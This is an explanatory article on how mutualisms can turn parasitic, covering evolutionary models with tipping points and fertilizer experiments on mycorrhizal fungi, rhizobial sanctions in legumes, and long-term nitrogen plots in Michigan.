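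Guests reduced average host lifespan when the reservoir held few raiders and increased it when there were more, provided the raiders were of intermediate deadliness. An even larger reservoir left too few free nests for the guests to persist. Guests never became net helpers once the raider death rate exceeded about 0.75, because such raiders killed colonies so fast that they occupied few nests, which left the guests little to protect against.

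These guests are mutualists only under a broad definition. They clip the wings of the hosts' reproductive ants, and the model assumes that a colony with guests founds no new colonies. The extra years a colony gains from having guests produce offspring only if the guests die first and leave the hosts alive. Sarkar and colleagues therefore claim only that the guests help the colony survive. Their formula for colony lifespan is approximate because it weights a colony's possible fates by the share of nests in each state at one moment, which undercounts raided colonies because they die quickly.

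The team compared the model with nests excavated at nine sites between 2008 and 2024. In the model, guests never occupied more than about 60 per cent of unraided nests, whereas in some field samples they occupied every nest. Most of those samples were small, so chance could explain the discrepancy. The comparison tests only how common guests are. To test whether guests help, researchers would need to vary the threat, as others have done with the ants that guard acacia trees.

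### When both partners evolve

In all these models, the partners' inherited traits stay the same. Jäger and colleagues instead let a host and its partner evolve in response to each other. In each interaction the host gives the partner a benefit bP, and the partner gives the host a benefit bH. Each pays a cost in proportion to what it gives, cH per unit for the host and cP per unit for the partner. The partner's net effect on the host is therefore:

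β = bH − cH × bP

With the baseline values bP = 5 and cH = 0.6, the host loses 3 in an interaction. A partner that gives back 4 has a β of +1, and one that gives back 2 has a β of −1.

The host's trait is α, its ability to discriminate, meaning how strongly it adjusts its dealings to the partner's quality. The frequency of interaction is:

f = 1/(1 + e^(−αβ))

where e is the constant 2.718. A host with α = 0 interacts half the time with any partner. As α rises, f approaches 1 for a helpful partner and 0 for a harmful one. The formula covers a plant that sends less sugar to poor root nodules as well as a fish that swims away from a cleaner that bites. Discrimination has its own cost, cD per unit of α, so that:

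host fitness = fβ − cD × α

partner fitness = f × ((1 − cP × cH) × bP − cP × β)

The remaining baseline values are cP = 0.6 and cD = 0.1, so the partner gains 3.2 − 0.6β from each interaction. This gain is always positive and increases as the partner gives less.

| Host's discrimination (α) | Partner's effect (β) | Interaction frequency (f) | Host fitness | Partner fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
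| 0 | +1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 1.30 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.90 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.88 | +0.68 | 2.29 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.12 | −0.32 | 0.45 |

If the host doesn't discriminate between helpful and harmful partners, a partner gains more by harming it than by helping it. If the host discriminates well, the partner gains about five times as much by helping as by harming, because the host mostly excludes harmful partners.

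Jäger and colleagues assume that each trait evolves in small steps towards higher fitness for its bearer, and faster when the gain is steeper. With the baseline values, solving the equations gives two stable end points. The first, near α = 2.1 and β = +1.0, is a mutualism with a discriminating host. In the second, near α = 0.3 and β = −0.6, the host hardly discriminates and the partner harms it. The partner's fitness is about 2.3 in the mutualism and 1.6 in the harmful state, so both sides are worse off in the harmful state. Evolution can still settle there because selection acts on small differences between neighbouring trait values and cannot favour a distant state, even one that is better for both sides.

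There is no stable end point between mutualism and parasitism. If the partner has no effect on the host, discrimination lowers the host's fitness without any benefit, so it declines, and the partner then evolves to give less. A partnership that becomes slightly mutualistic can revert for the same reason.

The outcome of a partnership depends on its starting point and on how fast each side evolves. When the partner evolves much faster, as microbes usually do, mutualism is stable only if the host already discriminates, with α above about 0.55. When the two evolve at similar speeds, even a very harmful partner can become a mutualist, because severe harm strongly favours discrimination in the host. A host that evolves much faster than its partner does badly, because it stops discriminating as soon as the partner becomes nearly harmless.

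#### The tipping point and the way back

Jäger and colleagues then raised the costs gradually. At first, the mutualism shifts slightly but persists. When cP, the partner's cost of helping, passes about 0.8, the mutualistic end point disappears and only the harmful one remains. The partner gives less, so the host gains less from discriminating and does less of it, which leads the partner to give less still. The same collapse occurs if cD, the cost of discriminating, rises above about 0.26. Raising the host's cost of helping or reducing what it gives the partner can also cause a collapse. For rhizobia, fertilizing the soil resembles a rise in cP, because they must fix more nitrogen to provide the same benefit to a plant that can get nitrogen elsewhere.

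Reversing the environmental change restores the old costs but not the mutualism, which also depended on a discriminating host. This effect is called hysteresis. If cP returns to 0.6 after the collapse, the mutualistic end point exists again, but the host's discrimination has fallen to about 0.3. A partner that now became fully helpful, with a β of +1, would earn 1.50, compared with 1.62 if it continued to do harm. The host has no reason to change either, because a little more discrimination would bring no net benefit.

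Populations can escape this trap. When the team simulated individual organisms with random mutations, populations sometimes jumped from one stable state to the other, more often if single mutations had large effects. Reducing the costs below their original level makes the harmful state less stable and such jumps more likely. The model holds costs fixed, although they can evolve, for instance if rhizobia come to fix nitrogen more efficiently. It also gives hosts only one kind of partner at a time. A host with both good and bad partners would benefit more from continuing to discriminate between them, which might prevent the collapse.

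No experiment has tested whether such a collapse is reversible, and Jäger and colleagues knew of no attempt even to detect such a tipping point. Experiments on legumes had shown that added nitrogen can make rhizobia evolve to cooperate less, as the model predicts, but those results would also fit a gradual decline with no threshold. To test the model properly, researchers would have to raise nitrogen in small steps over many generations, measure the bacteria's net effect on the plant at each step, and then lower the nitrogen again. They would also have to separate evolved changes from nitrogen's direct effect on the plant.

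## Fertilizer experiments with plants and mycorrhizal fungi

Fertilizer experiments can directly test whether a mutualism turns parasitic, because fertilizer changes the value of what one partner supplies. According to Hoeksema and Bruna, there have been thousands of field and laboratory experiments on mycorrhizas.

### How the trade works

About 70 per cent of plant species form arbuscular mycorrhizas, in which fungal threads called hyphae grow from the soil into the root's cortex, the tissue beneath its surface. The hyphae enter individual cells and branch into tiny tree-shaped structures called arbuscules. The plant builds a membrane around the branches that separates the fungus from the rest of the cell's contents.

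The exchange takes place across this membrane. Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026) explain in the review *From invitation to eviction* that the fungus releases phosphate, the form of phosphorus that plants absorb, into a narrow gap. Transporter proteins in the plant's membrane then carry it into the cell, using energy from proton pumps. Sugars and fats pass the other way. Nitrogen also reaches the plant through the fungus, but biologists know less about its route. Each arbuscule breaks down within days, and new ones form elsewhere in the root.

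Hyphae need little carbon to absorb phosphate because they are so thin. The carbon needed to build a tube depends roughly on its volume, while its capacity to absorb depends on its surface area. A tube of radius r has 2/r units of surface per unit of volume, so halving the radius doubles the absorbing surface built from the same carbon. In *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* (2026), Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues measured hyphal radii from about 1 to 7 thousandths of a millimetre and calculated that a metre of typical hypha takes up about a millionth of a gram of phosphorus a day.

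According to figures that Bisot and colleagues cite, plants give their fungi an average of 6 per cent of the carbon they fix, and fungi can supply up to 80 per cent of a plant's phosphorus. Science News' *Plants and fungi recognize generous trading partners* gives an older range of 4 to 20 per cent for the carbon. But roots also absorb phosphate directly, so the share of phosphorus that a fungus supplies isn't the same as what the plant gains by having the fungus.

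### Which nutrient is scarce

Phosphorus fertilizer makes the fungus less useful to the plant, as in the earlier worked example, but the effect of nitrogen fertilizer depends on how much phosphorus the soil contains. A plant short of nitrogen can't build enough of the proteins it needs for photosynthesis, so it has little carbon to give the fungus. If phosphorus is scarce too, added nitrogen gives the plant more carbon and increases its need for phosphorus, which should make the fungus more valuable. If phosphorus is plentiful, added nitrogen removes the last important shortage, and the plant gains little from the fungus.

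In an influential review, *Functioning of mycorrhizal associations along the mutualism-parasitism continuum*, Johnson, Graham and Smith (1997) analysed mycorrhizas by their costs and benefits, which can result in either mutualism or parasitism. They reported no new experiment, and so no effect size of their own, but called for quantitative models of how mycorrhizas function and for experiments to test those models in natural systems.

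The largest early test of such ideas was *A meta-analysis of context-dependency in plant response to inoculation with mycorrhizal fungi* (Hoeksema, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2010), which combined results from many experiments to get 1,994 comparisons between plants with and without added fungi. These included ectomycorrhizal fungi, which sheathe the root tips of many trees and don't form arbuscules. Because many publications omitted details such as fertilizer treatment, each of the four main analyses used only 306 to 616 comparisons. Plants with added fungi were on average 43 to 84 per cent heavier, depending on the analysis (average log response ratios of 0.36 to 0.61).

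In three of the four analyses, nitrogen fertilizer was one of the best predictors of the result, and plants that received it gained substantially less from the fungi. Phosphorus fertilizer was a poor predictor in all four, which is surprising because phosphorus is the main nutrient the fungi supply.

In a separate analysis of 130 comparisons, Hoeksema and colleagues used the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in the tissues of fungus-free plants to judge which nutrient was scarcer. They counted a ratio below 14 as a shortage of nitrogen and one above 16 as a shortage of phosphorus.

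| Scarcer nutrient | Average log response ratio | Extra weight with fungi |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 0.50 | 65% |
| Nitrogen | 0.24 | 27% |

Fungus-free plants had an average nitrogen-to-phosphorus ratio of 13.1 in experiments with nitrogen fertilizer and 18.8 in those without it. Adding nitrogen should raise the ratio, so the lower figure suggests that the researchers who added it were probably working mostly with soils low in nitrogen and high in phosphorus. In such soils, nitrogen fertilizer would leave plants short of neither nutrient and make the fungus less valuable, as theory predicts. Hoeksema and colleagues could not confirm this because few publications reported soil fertility. They also did not directly test the opposite prediction, that nitrogen makes the fungus more valuable in phosphorus-poor soil.

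On average, the fungi became less beneficial but not parasitic. Even plants short of nitrogen grew better with fungi on average, although individual results ranged from clear losses to large gains at almost every nutrient ratio. The best models accounted for only a quarter to two-fifths of the variation. Many of the experiments used a single species of fungus. In laboratory studies of arbuscular fungi, plants gained more from several species or from whole soil, so pot experiments with one fungus may underestimate what plants gain in nature.

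### Whether plants favour better fungi

A plant could limit its losses by giving less carbon to fungi that return little. The best-known evidence that plants do this comes from Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011), *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*. They grew fungi with living pieces of root in dishes (a setup described in MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi*). In one experiment, a fungus grew beside two roots, one of which had received extra sugar. In the reverse experiment, a root grew beside fungi with and without extra phosphate. Roots sent more carbon to fungi that had more phosphorus to offer, and fungi sent more phosphorus to roots that supplied more carbon. Kiers and colleagues concluded that each side rewards the partners offering the best rate of exchange, so neither can exploit the other for long.

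They also traced labelled carbon in whole plants of barrel medic, a small legume, and found more of it in the more cooperative of the fungi they compared. This experiment covered only one plant species and a few closely related fungi. Weber, Bascompte and colleagues (2024), in *Plant choice between arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal species results in increased plant P acquisition*, tested 24 combinations of four plant species and six fungi. They divided each root system between two compartments, which could hold different fungi, and traced carbon and phosphorus with radioactive labels. Fungal species that delivered more phosphorus received more carbon when plants had a choice, but the evidence that individual plants favoured the better of their own two fungi was ambiguous. The pattern across species could arise without such a preference, for example if vigorous fungi absorb more phosphorus and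 also draw more carbon.

Another objection comes from an experiment on ectomycorrhizas, described in the review *Digging Deeper*. Pine root tips containing more nitrogen received more carbon, even when they had no fungus. The plant may send carbon wherever nitrogen is abundant. This would often favour a fungus that supplies plenty of nitrogen, but it would equally favour a root tip that had absorbed the nitrogen itself.

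Giving carbon to the fungi may also reduce the plant's growth less than the amount suggests. *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum* (2025) discusses the "surplus carbon" hypothesis alongside the market account. Under this hypothesis, plants short of minerals make more sugar than they can use for growth, and some of the excess goes to fungi, so giving it up would hardly reduce growth.

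Bisot and colleagues have since followed the trade over time. They used a robot to photograph fungal networks attached to carrot roots in dishes, then estimated carbon use from the networks' volume and phosphorus delivery from their surface area. On average, the fungi used about 3 grams of carbon for every gram of phosphorus they delivered. This ratio was similar across five fungal strains and hardly changed when the researchers cut the available phosphorus by more than half, but it did change with a different strain of carrot. The figure is uncertain because it depends on an assumed efficiency of carbon use, and individual networks varied widely.

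This regularity is consistent with reciprocal exchange, but the same exchange rate could leave a plant in fertilized soil with a net loss. The roots in the dishes could obtain new phosphorus only through the fungus, whereas roots in rich soil can absorb it directly.

Korai and colleagues conclude that biologists have not yet shown that plants judge individual arbuscules by their performance. They use the word "sanction" only when a fungus contributes less, is treated worse as a result, and then grows or reproduces less. Tracing carbon shows how the plant treats the fungus, but not how that treatment affects the fungus's fitness.

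### Whether fertilizer favours worse fungi

If plants favour better fungi only when phosphorus is scarce, fertilizer could allow worse ones to spread. The conference abstract *Reciprocal exchange of limiting resources as a mechanism for the maintenance of mycorrhizal mutualism* reports an experiment on this preference in crow garlic. At the lowest level of soil phosphorus, the plants sent 3.09 times as much carbon to the more beneficial of two fungi. When the researchers doubled or quadrupled the phosphorus, the preference disappeared. The difference in how much phosphorus the two fungi supplied also shrank, so the plants had less to gain from favouring the better one.

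A change in carbon supply can alter competition between fungi over several plant generations. Werner, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking plant preference for higher‐quality mycorrhizal symbionts under varying CO2 conditions*, grew barrel medic with an equal mixture of two fungi. *Rhizophagus irregularis* is the better partner, while *Glomus aggregatum* stores much of its phosphorus in a form that plants can't use. After 12 weeks, the researchers used roots and soil from each pot to infect the next plant, continuing for three plant generations.

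The better fungus increased its share more at higher carbon dioxide levels, perhaps because plants with more carbon could favour it more strongly. The team had only one growth chamber for each level, so some other difference between the chambers could have contributed. They also gave every plant the same fertilizer, with extra nitrogen and reduced phosphorus to encourage the fungi, so the experiment shows that conditions can change the mix of partners, but it doesn't show that fertilizer does.

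Helpful fungi may become less common even without fertilizer. In another conference abstract, the ecologist James Bever reports that plants gain less from their fungal community over time. This fits the theory that acquiring phosphorus and delivering it to the plant reduces a fungus's fitness, which puts the most helpful fungi at a disadvantage. In the fertility model described earlier, richer soil makes it easier for an unhelpful fungus to invade. Together, these results make it plausible that fertilized soils favour less helpful fungi, but none of them measures how much of a plant's loss in a fertilized field comes from a change in the fungi.

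### Why some plants grow less with a fungus

Plants with mycorrhizal fungi sometimes grow less than plants without them, and researchers disagree about why. The traditional explanation is carbon drain, in which the plant loses more growth by giving carbon to the fungus than it gains from the nutrients the fungus returns. The main alternative is that a colonised root absorbs less phosphate through its own surface and the fungus does not supply enough to make up the difference.

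Suppose a root alone absorbs 10 units of phosphorus. With a fungus, it absorbs 4 units itself and receives 5 through the fungus, for a total of 9. Radioactive labels would show that the fungus supplied more than half of the plant's phosphorus, yet the plant would have less than it would have without the fungus. The plant could therefore grow less even if it gave the fungus very little carbon.

The results of *Can Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Fungi Reduce the Growth of Agricultural Weeds?* (2011) fit carbon drain fairly well, since the soil was rich in phosphorus and the weeds that lost growth had heavily colonised roots. But the paper also cites other studies that found losses in lightly colonised plants, where so little fungus could hardly consume much carbon. In those cases, the root might be taking up less, or the plant might be diverting resources to defend itself against the fungus.

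A fungus considered a good partner can also reduce plant growth. *Using High-Throughput Phenotyping to Explore Growth Responses to Mycorrhizal Fungi and Zinc* reports that *R. irregularis*, the better partner in Werner's experiment, reduced shoot growth in tomato, barrel medic and barley. The loss became visible 33 days after planting in tomato, 39 in barrel medic and 43 in barley. The paper does not determine the mechanism, and it suggests that journals may publish too few negative results. If so, meta-analyses overestimate the average benefit, although Hoeksema and colleagues saw no sign of such a bias in their data.

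Plants can also lose growth to mycorrhizal fungi in poorer soil. In *Interactive Effects of Mycorrhizae, Soil Phosphorus, and Light on Growth*, a study of ribwort plantain, the fungus reduced growth overall, but the loss was not greatest in dim light and phosphorus-rich soil, where theory predicts the exchange is worst for the plant. The fungus colonised the roots well but formed arbuscules in only about 2 per cent of them, so it may have consumed carbon while delivering very little.

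Dau, Wongkaew and colleagues (2026) report in *Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis Imposes a Net Carbon Cost on Maize* that the fungi were a net carbon drain on plants with sufficient phosphorus, as the usual account predicts. A month later, the same group reported in *Arbuscular Mycorrhiza Fungi Reduce Photosystem II Efficiency in Phosphorus-Deficient Maize* (2026) that the fungi brought no growth benefit when phosphorus was short either, and that they reduced the efficiency of photosystem II, the protein complex that begins photosynthesis. Scarce phosphorus therefore does not guarantee mutualism.

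To separate the two explanations, researchers need to measure the plant's total phosphorus and the carbon it loses. Lendenmann et al. (2011) used a suitable design, comparing barrel medic grown with each of three fungi against fungus-free plants given different amounts of phosphorus. If a plant with a fungus weighs less than one without but contains as much phosphorus, a phosphorus shortage can't explain the difference. Extra carbon dioxide should help a plant that is losing too much carbon, and extra phosphate should help one whose root has stopped absorbing enough phosphorus.

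Either mechanism could make the fungus a parasite. But most of these experiments measured only plant weight over a few weeks in pots, so they would miss any protection the fungus gives against diseases that weren't present.

### How far plants can avoid the cost

When phosphorus is plentiful, many plants reduce their fungi by releasing less of the compounds that make hyphae branch near the root and by forming fewer new arbuscules. Korai and colleagues note that phosphorus suppresses new arbuscules more than existing ones. Arbuscules are short-lived, so a plant can still reduce the total quickly by not replacing them.

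This response involves the whole plant. According to *Unraveling the Initial Plant Hormone Signaling, Metabolic Mechanisms and Plant Defense*, phosphorus sprayed on the leaves also suppresses colonisation of the roots. The review attributes part of the effect to hormones that increase when phosphorus is high, and describes a simple calculation of costs and benefits as an incomplete explanation. A plant could therefore reduce its fungi in response to its own phosphorus level, without detecting how much any fungus had supplied.

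Such control may prevent many losses, but the weeds in phosphorus-rich soil still had heavily colonised roots and grew less. In *The continuum concept remains a useful framework for studying mycorrhizal functioning*, Johnson and Graham therefore treat control over the symbiosis as a main influence on its harms and benefits, alongside the exchange of resources. In the same fertilized soil, fungi could harm one plant species but not another simply because the second restricts colonisation more effectively.

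## Experiments on legumes, rhizobia and nitrogen fertilizer

Researchers can test host control more directly in legumes than in mycorrhizas, because they can stop rhizobia from fixing nitrogen without altering the bacteria. Rhizobia also reproduce fast enough to evolve during a long field experiment, so researchers can use plots fertilized for decades to study how a mutualism evolves when the traded resource stays plentiful.

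### Why a bacterium might stop fixing nitrogen

Rhizobia use the enzyme nitrogenase to turn nitrogen gas into ammonia. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* describes how legume roots release compounds called flavonoids, compatible rhizobia respond with their own signals, and the root forms nodules, small swellings that the bacteria colonise. Inside, some bacteria become bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen, and the plant supplies them with carbon. Rhizobia can multiply to high densities inside a nodule, which releases them into the soil when it ages and breaks down.

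The benefit to bacteroids depends on the plant. Soybean bacteroids can reproduce after leaving the nodule, but according to *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, pea bacteroids die when the nodule does, and only bacteria that never became bacteroids return to the soil.

Fixing nitrogen uses energy that a bacterium could otherwise use for its own growth. The nitrogen helps the plant grow and supply more carbon, but several lineages of rhizobia usually share a plant, and all of them benefit. For example, if one lineage uses 30 units of carbon to fix nitrogen, and the extra plant growth returns 60 units divided equally among ten lineages, that lineage gets back 6 units and loses 24 overall. If all ten fix nitrogen, each uses 30 units and receives 600 ÷ 10 = 60. Each then gains 30 units, but any one of them would gain more by stopping while the others continued.

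West, Kiers and colleagues (2002), in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, used mathematical models to test whether such shared benefits could explain why rhizobia fix nitrogen. They concluded that substantial fixation evolves only if plants send more resources to the nodules that fix more, or keep those nodules alive longer. In the example, a plant would have to cut a non-fixing lineage's carbon by more than about 24 units to remove its advantage. A lineage that fixes half as much nitrogen as a full fixer saves only half as much carbon as a non-fixer, so a smaller cut would be enough, but the plant would have to respond to a smaller difference in fixation.

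Rhizobia that don't fix nitrogen have an advantage where plants can't separate them from strains that do. *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* describes an experiment in which researchers infected legumes with normal rhizobia and mutants unable to fix nitrogen. About 40 per cent of the nodules contained both, and in those nodules the mutants outgrew the normal bacteria.

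### Soybeans in air without nitrogen

In 2003, Toby Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and Ford Denison published the first experimental evidence for legume sanctions. They gave soybean roots a normal strain of rhizobia, then replaced the air around some of the nodules with 80 per cent argon, which is inert, and 20 per cent oxygen. This mixture contained only about 0.03 per cent nitrogen gas, and they estimated that it cut fixation to about 1 per cent of its normal rate. Control nodules received a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen like ordinary air.

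The same strain occupied both kinds of nodule, which avoided a problem with comparing different strains. A mutant that fixes no nitrogen may have other defects, so if it reproduces poorly, the plant may not be responsible.

The team repeated the comparison at three scales, treating whole plants in 11 pairs, one half of the root system in 12 plants, and single nodules in six experiments. The whole-plant result is the hardest to interpret, because a plant that receives no fixed nitrogen grows poorly and may have little carbon for any of its bacteria. At the other two scales, fixing and non-fixing nodules were on the same plant, so the plant's poor overall health can't explain a difference between them.

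At all three scales, preventing nitrogen fixation reduced the rhizobia's reproductive success by about half. In the experiments where fixing and non-fixing nodules shared a plant, the fixing nodules grew heavier. The sand or water around the roots contained about twice as many rhizobia when the bacteria had fixed nitrogen. Rhizobia from fixing nodules also survived better over the next five months in sand without a plant.

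The likely mechanism is reduced oxygen. Bacteroids need oxygen to respire, and the plant controls how easily it passes through a barrier in the nodule. Within 48 hours, the barrier around non-fixing nodules had become less permeable and the oxygen concentration inside had fallen. If the plant had cut off sugar first, the bacteria would have respired less and oxygen should have built up. The researchers also found no detectable difference in respiration when they supplied ample oxygen, which also suggests that sugar was not the immediate shortage. They did not test whether restoring the oxygen would restore the bacteria's reproduction, so the evidence is good but indirect.

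A shortage of nitrogen probably did not limit the bacteria's own growth. The researchers calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have let the bacteroids quadruple during the ten days of the single-nodule experiments, and nodules also import nitrogen from the rest of the plant.

Other legumes may respond in additional ways. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, researchers prevented nitrogen fixation in barrel medic with either a mutant rhizobial strain or an argon atmosphere. The plants changed how they distributed carbon to the nodules and activated some of their defences against infection.

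#### What counts as a cheat

The soybean experiments show that the plant responds to a failure to fix nitrogen, but they don't directly show that a genuine non-fixing strain would reproduce less than a fixing one. In *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out that nitrogenase keeps using energy to make hydrogen when there is no nitrogen gas. The bacteria in argon were therefore sanctioned without saving all the energy used in fixation. A strain that had shut down its nitrogenase would save that energy, which could offset some of the loss from sanctions. The review *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* cites reports from soybean and medic in which mutants that fixed no nitrogen did not necessarily reproduce less inside nodules.

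Plants sanction whole nodules rather than individual strains, so a non-fixing strain that shares a nodule with a better one can escape much of the penalty. This may help explain why such strains persist. The penalty is also milder than in some yuccas, which drop entire flowers. But sanctions are often a plant's only defence. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, peas did not exclude a non-fixing strain at infection, but the nodules it formed grew to less than half the area of those containing a fixing strain.

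Most of these tests compare bacteria that fix nitrogen with bacteria that fix none, but the greater threat may come from strains that fix somewhat less and keep the energy they save. In *Measured sanctions*, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) followed up the first experiments by varying the amount of nitrogen gas around soybean nodules. They concluded that the plants adjust the penalty to how much nitrogen the bacteria fix. This method also prevents the bacteria from keeping all the energy they save.

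### Whether fertilizer weakens sanctions

Most legumes, with some exceptions, put less into their nodules when soil nitrogen increases. Fertilizer weakens sanctions only if it reduces the relative advantage of good strains over bad ones. If a plant halves the carbon it sends to every nodule, both kinds of strain lose the same proportion, so sanctions are no weaker.

The evidence conflicts on whether nitrogen fertilizer alters legumes' control over rhizobia. Kiers, Rousseau and Denison found that nitrate reduced the rhizobia's fitness by the same proportion in better and worse soybean nodules. Regus, Gano and colleagues (2014) similarly concluded, in *Efficiency of partner choice and sanctions in Lotus*, that nitrogen fertilizer did not alter the host's control. But Fronk, Ortiz-Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia*,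 found the opposite in *Lotus japonicus*, where fertilized plants also withdrew from the symbiosis. Differences in the plants, bacterial strains or nitrogen dose could account for the disagreement, but no single experiment has yet reconciled the results.

Oono and colleagues tested the harder case, in which both strains fix nitrogen. Normal *Rhizobium etli* diverts some carbon into a storage lipid called PHB. A mutant that can't make PHB fixed more nitrogen for the carbon it respired, so the normal strain was the mediocre partner. PHB can help a bacterium after it leaves the plant. According to *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes*, rhizobia with large stores can multiply up to threefold without outside carbon.

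The team divided the roots of common bean plants between two halves of a pouch and put one strain on each side. They gave the plants 0, 1 or 5 millimolar nitrate and examined the nodules after seven weeks.

| Nitrate | Average nodule, efficient strain | Average nodule, mediocre strain | PHB per cell, mediocre strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 mg | 3.1 mg | 0.17 pg |
| 5 millimolar | 1.9 mg | 1.6 mg | 0.08 pg |

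Oono and colleagues found that, without nitrate, the mediocre strain had smaller nodules, as expected if plants impose sanctions. With nitrate, they could no longer detect a difference in size. A smaller size penalty would help the mediocre strain compete, but nitrate also halved the PHB that this strain gained by fixing less nitrogen. They could not say which effect was larger.

The evidence for the loss of sanctions is also weaker than the table suggests. Even without nitrate, the difference in nodule size was only marginally significant (P = 0.08), so it may have disappeared with nitrate by chance. The efficient strain also took about a week longer to form nodules, which complicates any comparison.

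Short experiments therefore do not settle how fertilizer should affect the evolution of rhizobia. Some models predict almost no effect, but Oono and colleagues note that these models assume plants can still penalise moderately poor strains when soil nitrogen is available.

### Clover after 22 years of fertilizer

A field experiment at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan allows researchers to test how added nitrogen affects the evolution of rhizobia. Since 1989, researchers have fertilized one plot in each of six pairs with nitrogen and left the other unfertilized. After 22 years, Weese, Heath and colleagues isolated 28 strains of rhizobia from the fertilized plots and 35 from the unfertilized ones, then tested each strain separately on three species of clover in a greenhouse (*Long‐term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less‐cooperative mutualists*, 2015).

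The team moved all the bacteria to the same greenhouse conditions to separate inherited differences from the immediate effect of fertilizer. Clover with strains from the fertilized plots still produced 17 to 30 per cent less biomass and contained less chlorophyll, a sign of nitrogen shortage, which showed that these bacteria had become worse partners. Katy Heath, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that mutualisms depend on a balance of trade and might disappear when nitrogen is no longer scarce.

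Strains from the fertilized plots did not form a separate branch of the rhizobial family tree, so a single inferior lineage had not taken over. Gordon, Klinger and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia*, traced part of the explanation to the symbiosis plasmid, a piece of DNA separate from the chromosome that bacteria can pass to one another. In clover rhizobia, it carries the genes for forming nodules and fixing nitrogen. The plasmid genes had a different history from the chromosome, and variation in *nifD*, a gene for part of nitrogenase, accounted for much of the variation in partner quality. Klinger, Lau and Heath (2016), in *Ecological genomics of mutualism decline in nitrogen-fixing bacteria*, also found signs of selection on symbiosis genes, while the rest of the genome continued to mix between strains.

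Selection by the nitrogen environment could have caused the decline even without relaxed sanctions. Nitrogen makes other plants grow taller, and they shade clover and make it rarer. Shaded clover has less carbon to give rhizobia. Where clover is rare, rhizobia spend more of their time in the soil, where the ability to fix nitrogen in nodules brings no benefit. The GEMS project page *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* describes a greenhouse experiment that varies nitrogen, light and legume density to separate these causes.

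Fertilizer doesn't always have this result either. In *Short-term fertilizer application alters phenotypic traits of symbiotic nitrogen fixing bacteria* (Simonsen, Han and colleagues, 2015), rhizobia from soil treated for a short period with a fertilizer containing all the common nutrients were better partners than those from untreated soil. Oono and colleagues also cite a field study that found that crop management had little effect on how well rhizobia served their hosts, although farming changes much besides nitrogen.

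### Rarer partners and worse partners

Testing one strain at a time measures the quality of the bacteria but not how easily a plant can find them. In the Michigan plots, whole soil from fertilized ground had reduced clover growth much more than single strains did, which suggested that the community of rhizobia had also changed. Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Contemporary evolution rivals the effects of rhizobium abundance on soil nitrogen availability*, had already compared changes in rhizobium quality and abundance in artificial communities and found that they had effects of similar size on soil nitrogen. Bedwell and colleagues then looked for both changes in field soil.

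In July 2022, after 33 years of fertilization, the team took four soil cores from each of the 12 plots, 48 in all. They mixed soil from each core with water and added 2 millilitres of the mixture to pots that each held a week-old seedling of white or alsike clover. None of the 288 inoculated plants received nitrogen fertilizer. Eight weeks later, the team weighed the shoots and sequenced bacterial DNA from the field soil, the potting soil, the soil around the roots and the nodules.

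Plants given soil from fertilized plots produced 55 per cent less shoot biomass. Relative to other rhizobia and their close relatives, the main clover symbiont, called ASV-E after its DNA sequence, was about three times rarer in the fertilized field soil and about 1.7 times rarer in the pots. It was not detectably rarer in the nodules that did form, probably because clover and this bacterium associate readily once they meet.

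The genus *Rhizobium* as a whole had not declined in the fertilized soil. Other members had become more common, but many of them rarely occurred in clover nodules. A survey that counted only the genus would therefore have missed that the plants had lost their usual partner.

The bacteria inside the nodules had also changed. Subtype C, a plasmid type that the group had previously linked to poor partner quality, was more than 28 times as abundant in nodules from plants given soil from fertilized plots. Plants grew less when this plasmid dominated their nodules, whichever plots the soil came from.

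#### Dividing the loss

Bedwell and colleagues compared the two changes with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions. The first regression predicted whether a plant formed nodules from the abundance of ASV-E in the original soil. The second predicted shoot biomass from nodulation, the dominance of the poor plasmid, and the abundance of ASV-E, to capture any remaining direct effect. Effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.44 means that soil with one standard deviation more ASV-E produced plants 0.44 standard deviations heavier.

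| Influence on clover biomass | Estimated effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Abundance of main symbiont, through nodule formation | 0.33 |
| Abundance of main symbiont, directly | 0.11 (P = 0.441) |
| Abundance, total ecological effect | 0.44 |
| Dominance of poor plasmid, evolutionary effect | −0.25 (P = 0.069) |

The ecological and evolutionary effects have opposite signs because more of the good symbiont helps the plant and more of the poor plasmid harms it. Their absolute sizes did not differ detectably (P = 0.33), so the team concluded that each accounted for roughly half of the lost benefit.

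"Roughly half" is a generous reading of these figures. The ecological estimate is nearly twice the evolutionary one, and failing to detect a difference between them in 48 soil cores doesn't show that they are equal. The evolutionary estimate also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the simpler comparison of plants with and without the poor plasmid supports it. Both estimates describe how strongly biomass varied with each factor, which isn't quite the same as how much of the 55 per cent each factor caused. It is safer to conclude that ecological and evolutionary effects both probably contributed.

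It is also uncertain how much of the change was evolution within a partner and how much was a swap of partners. Several closely related species share the DNA sequence that identifies ASV-E, so one could have partly replaced another unnoticed. The researchers also did not show which bacteria carried the poor plasmid. If it spread within the main symbiont, the change was evolution in that partner, but if other rhizobia brought it into the nodules, part of the change was a swap of partners.

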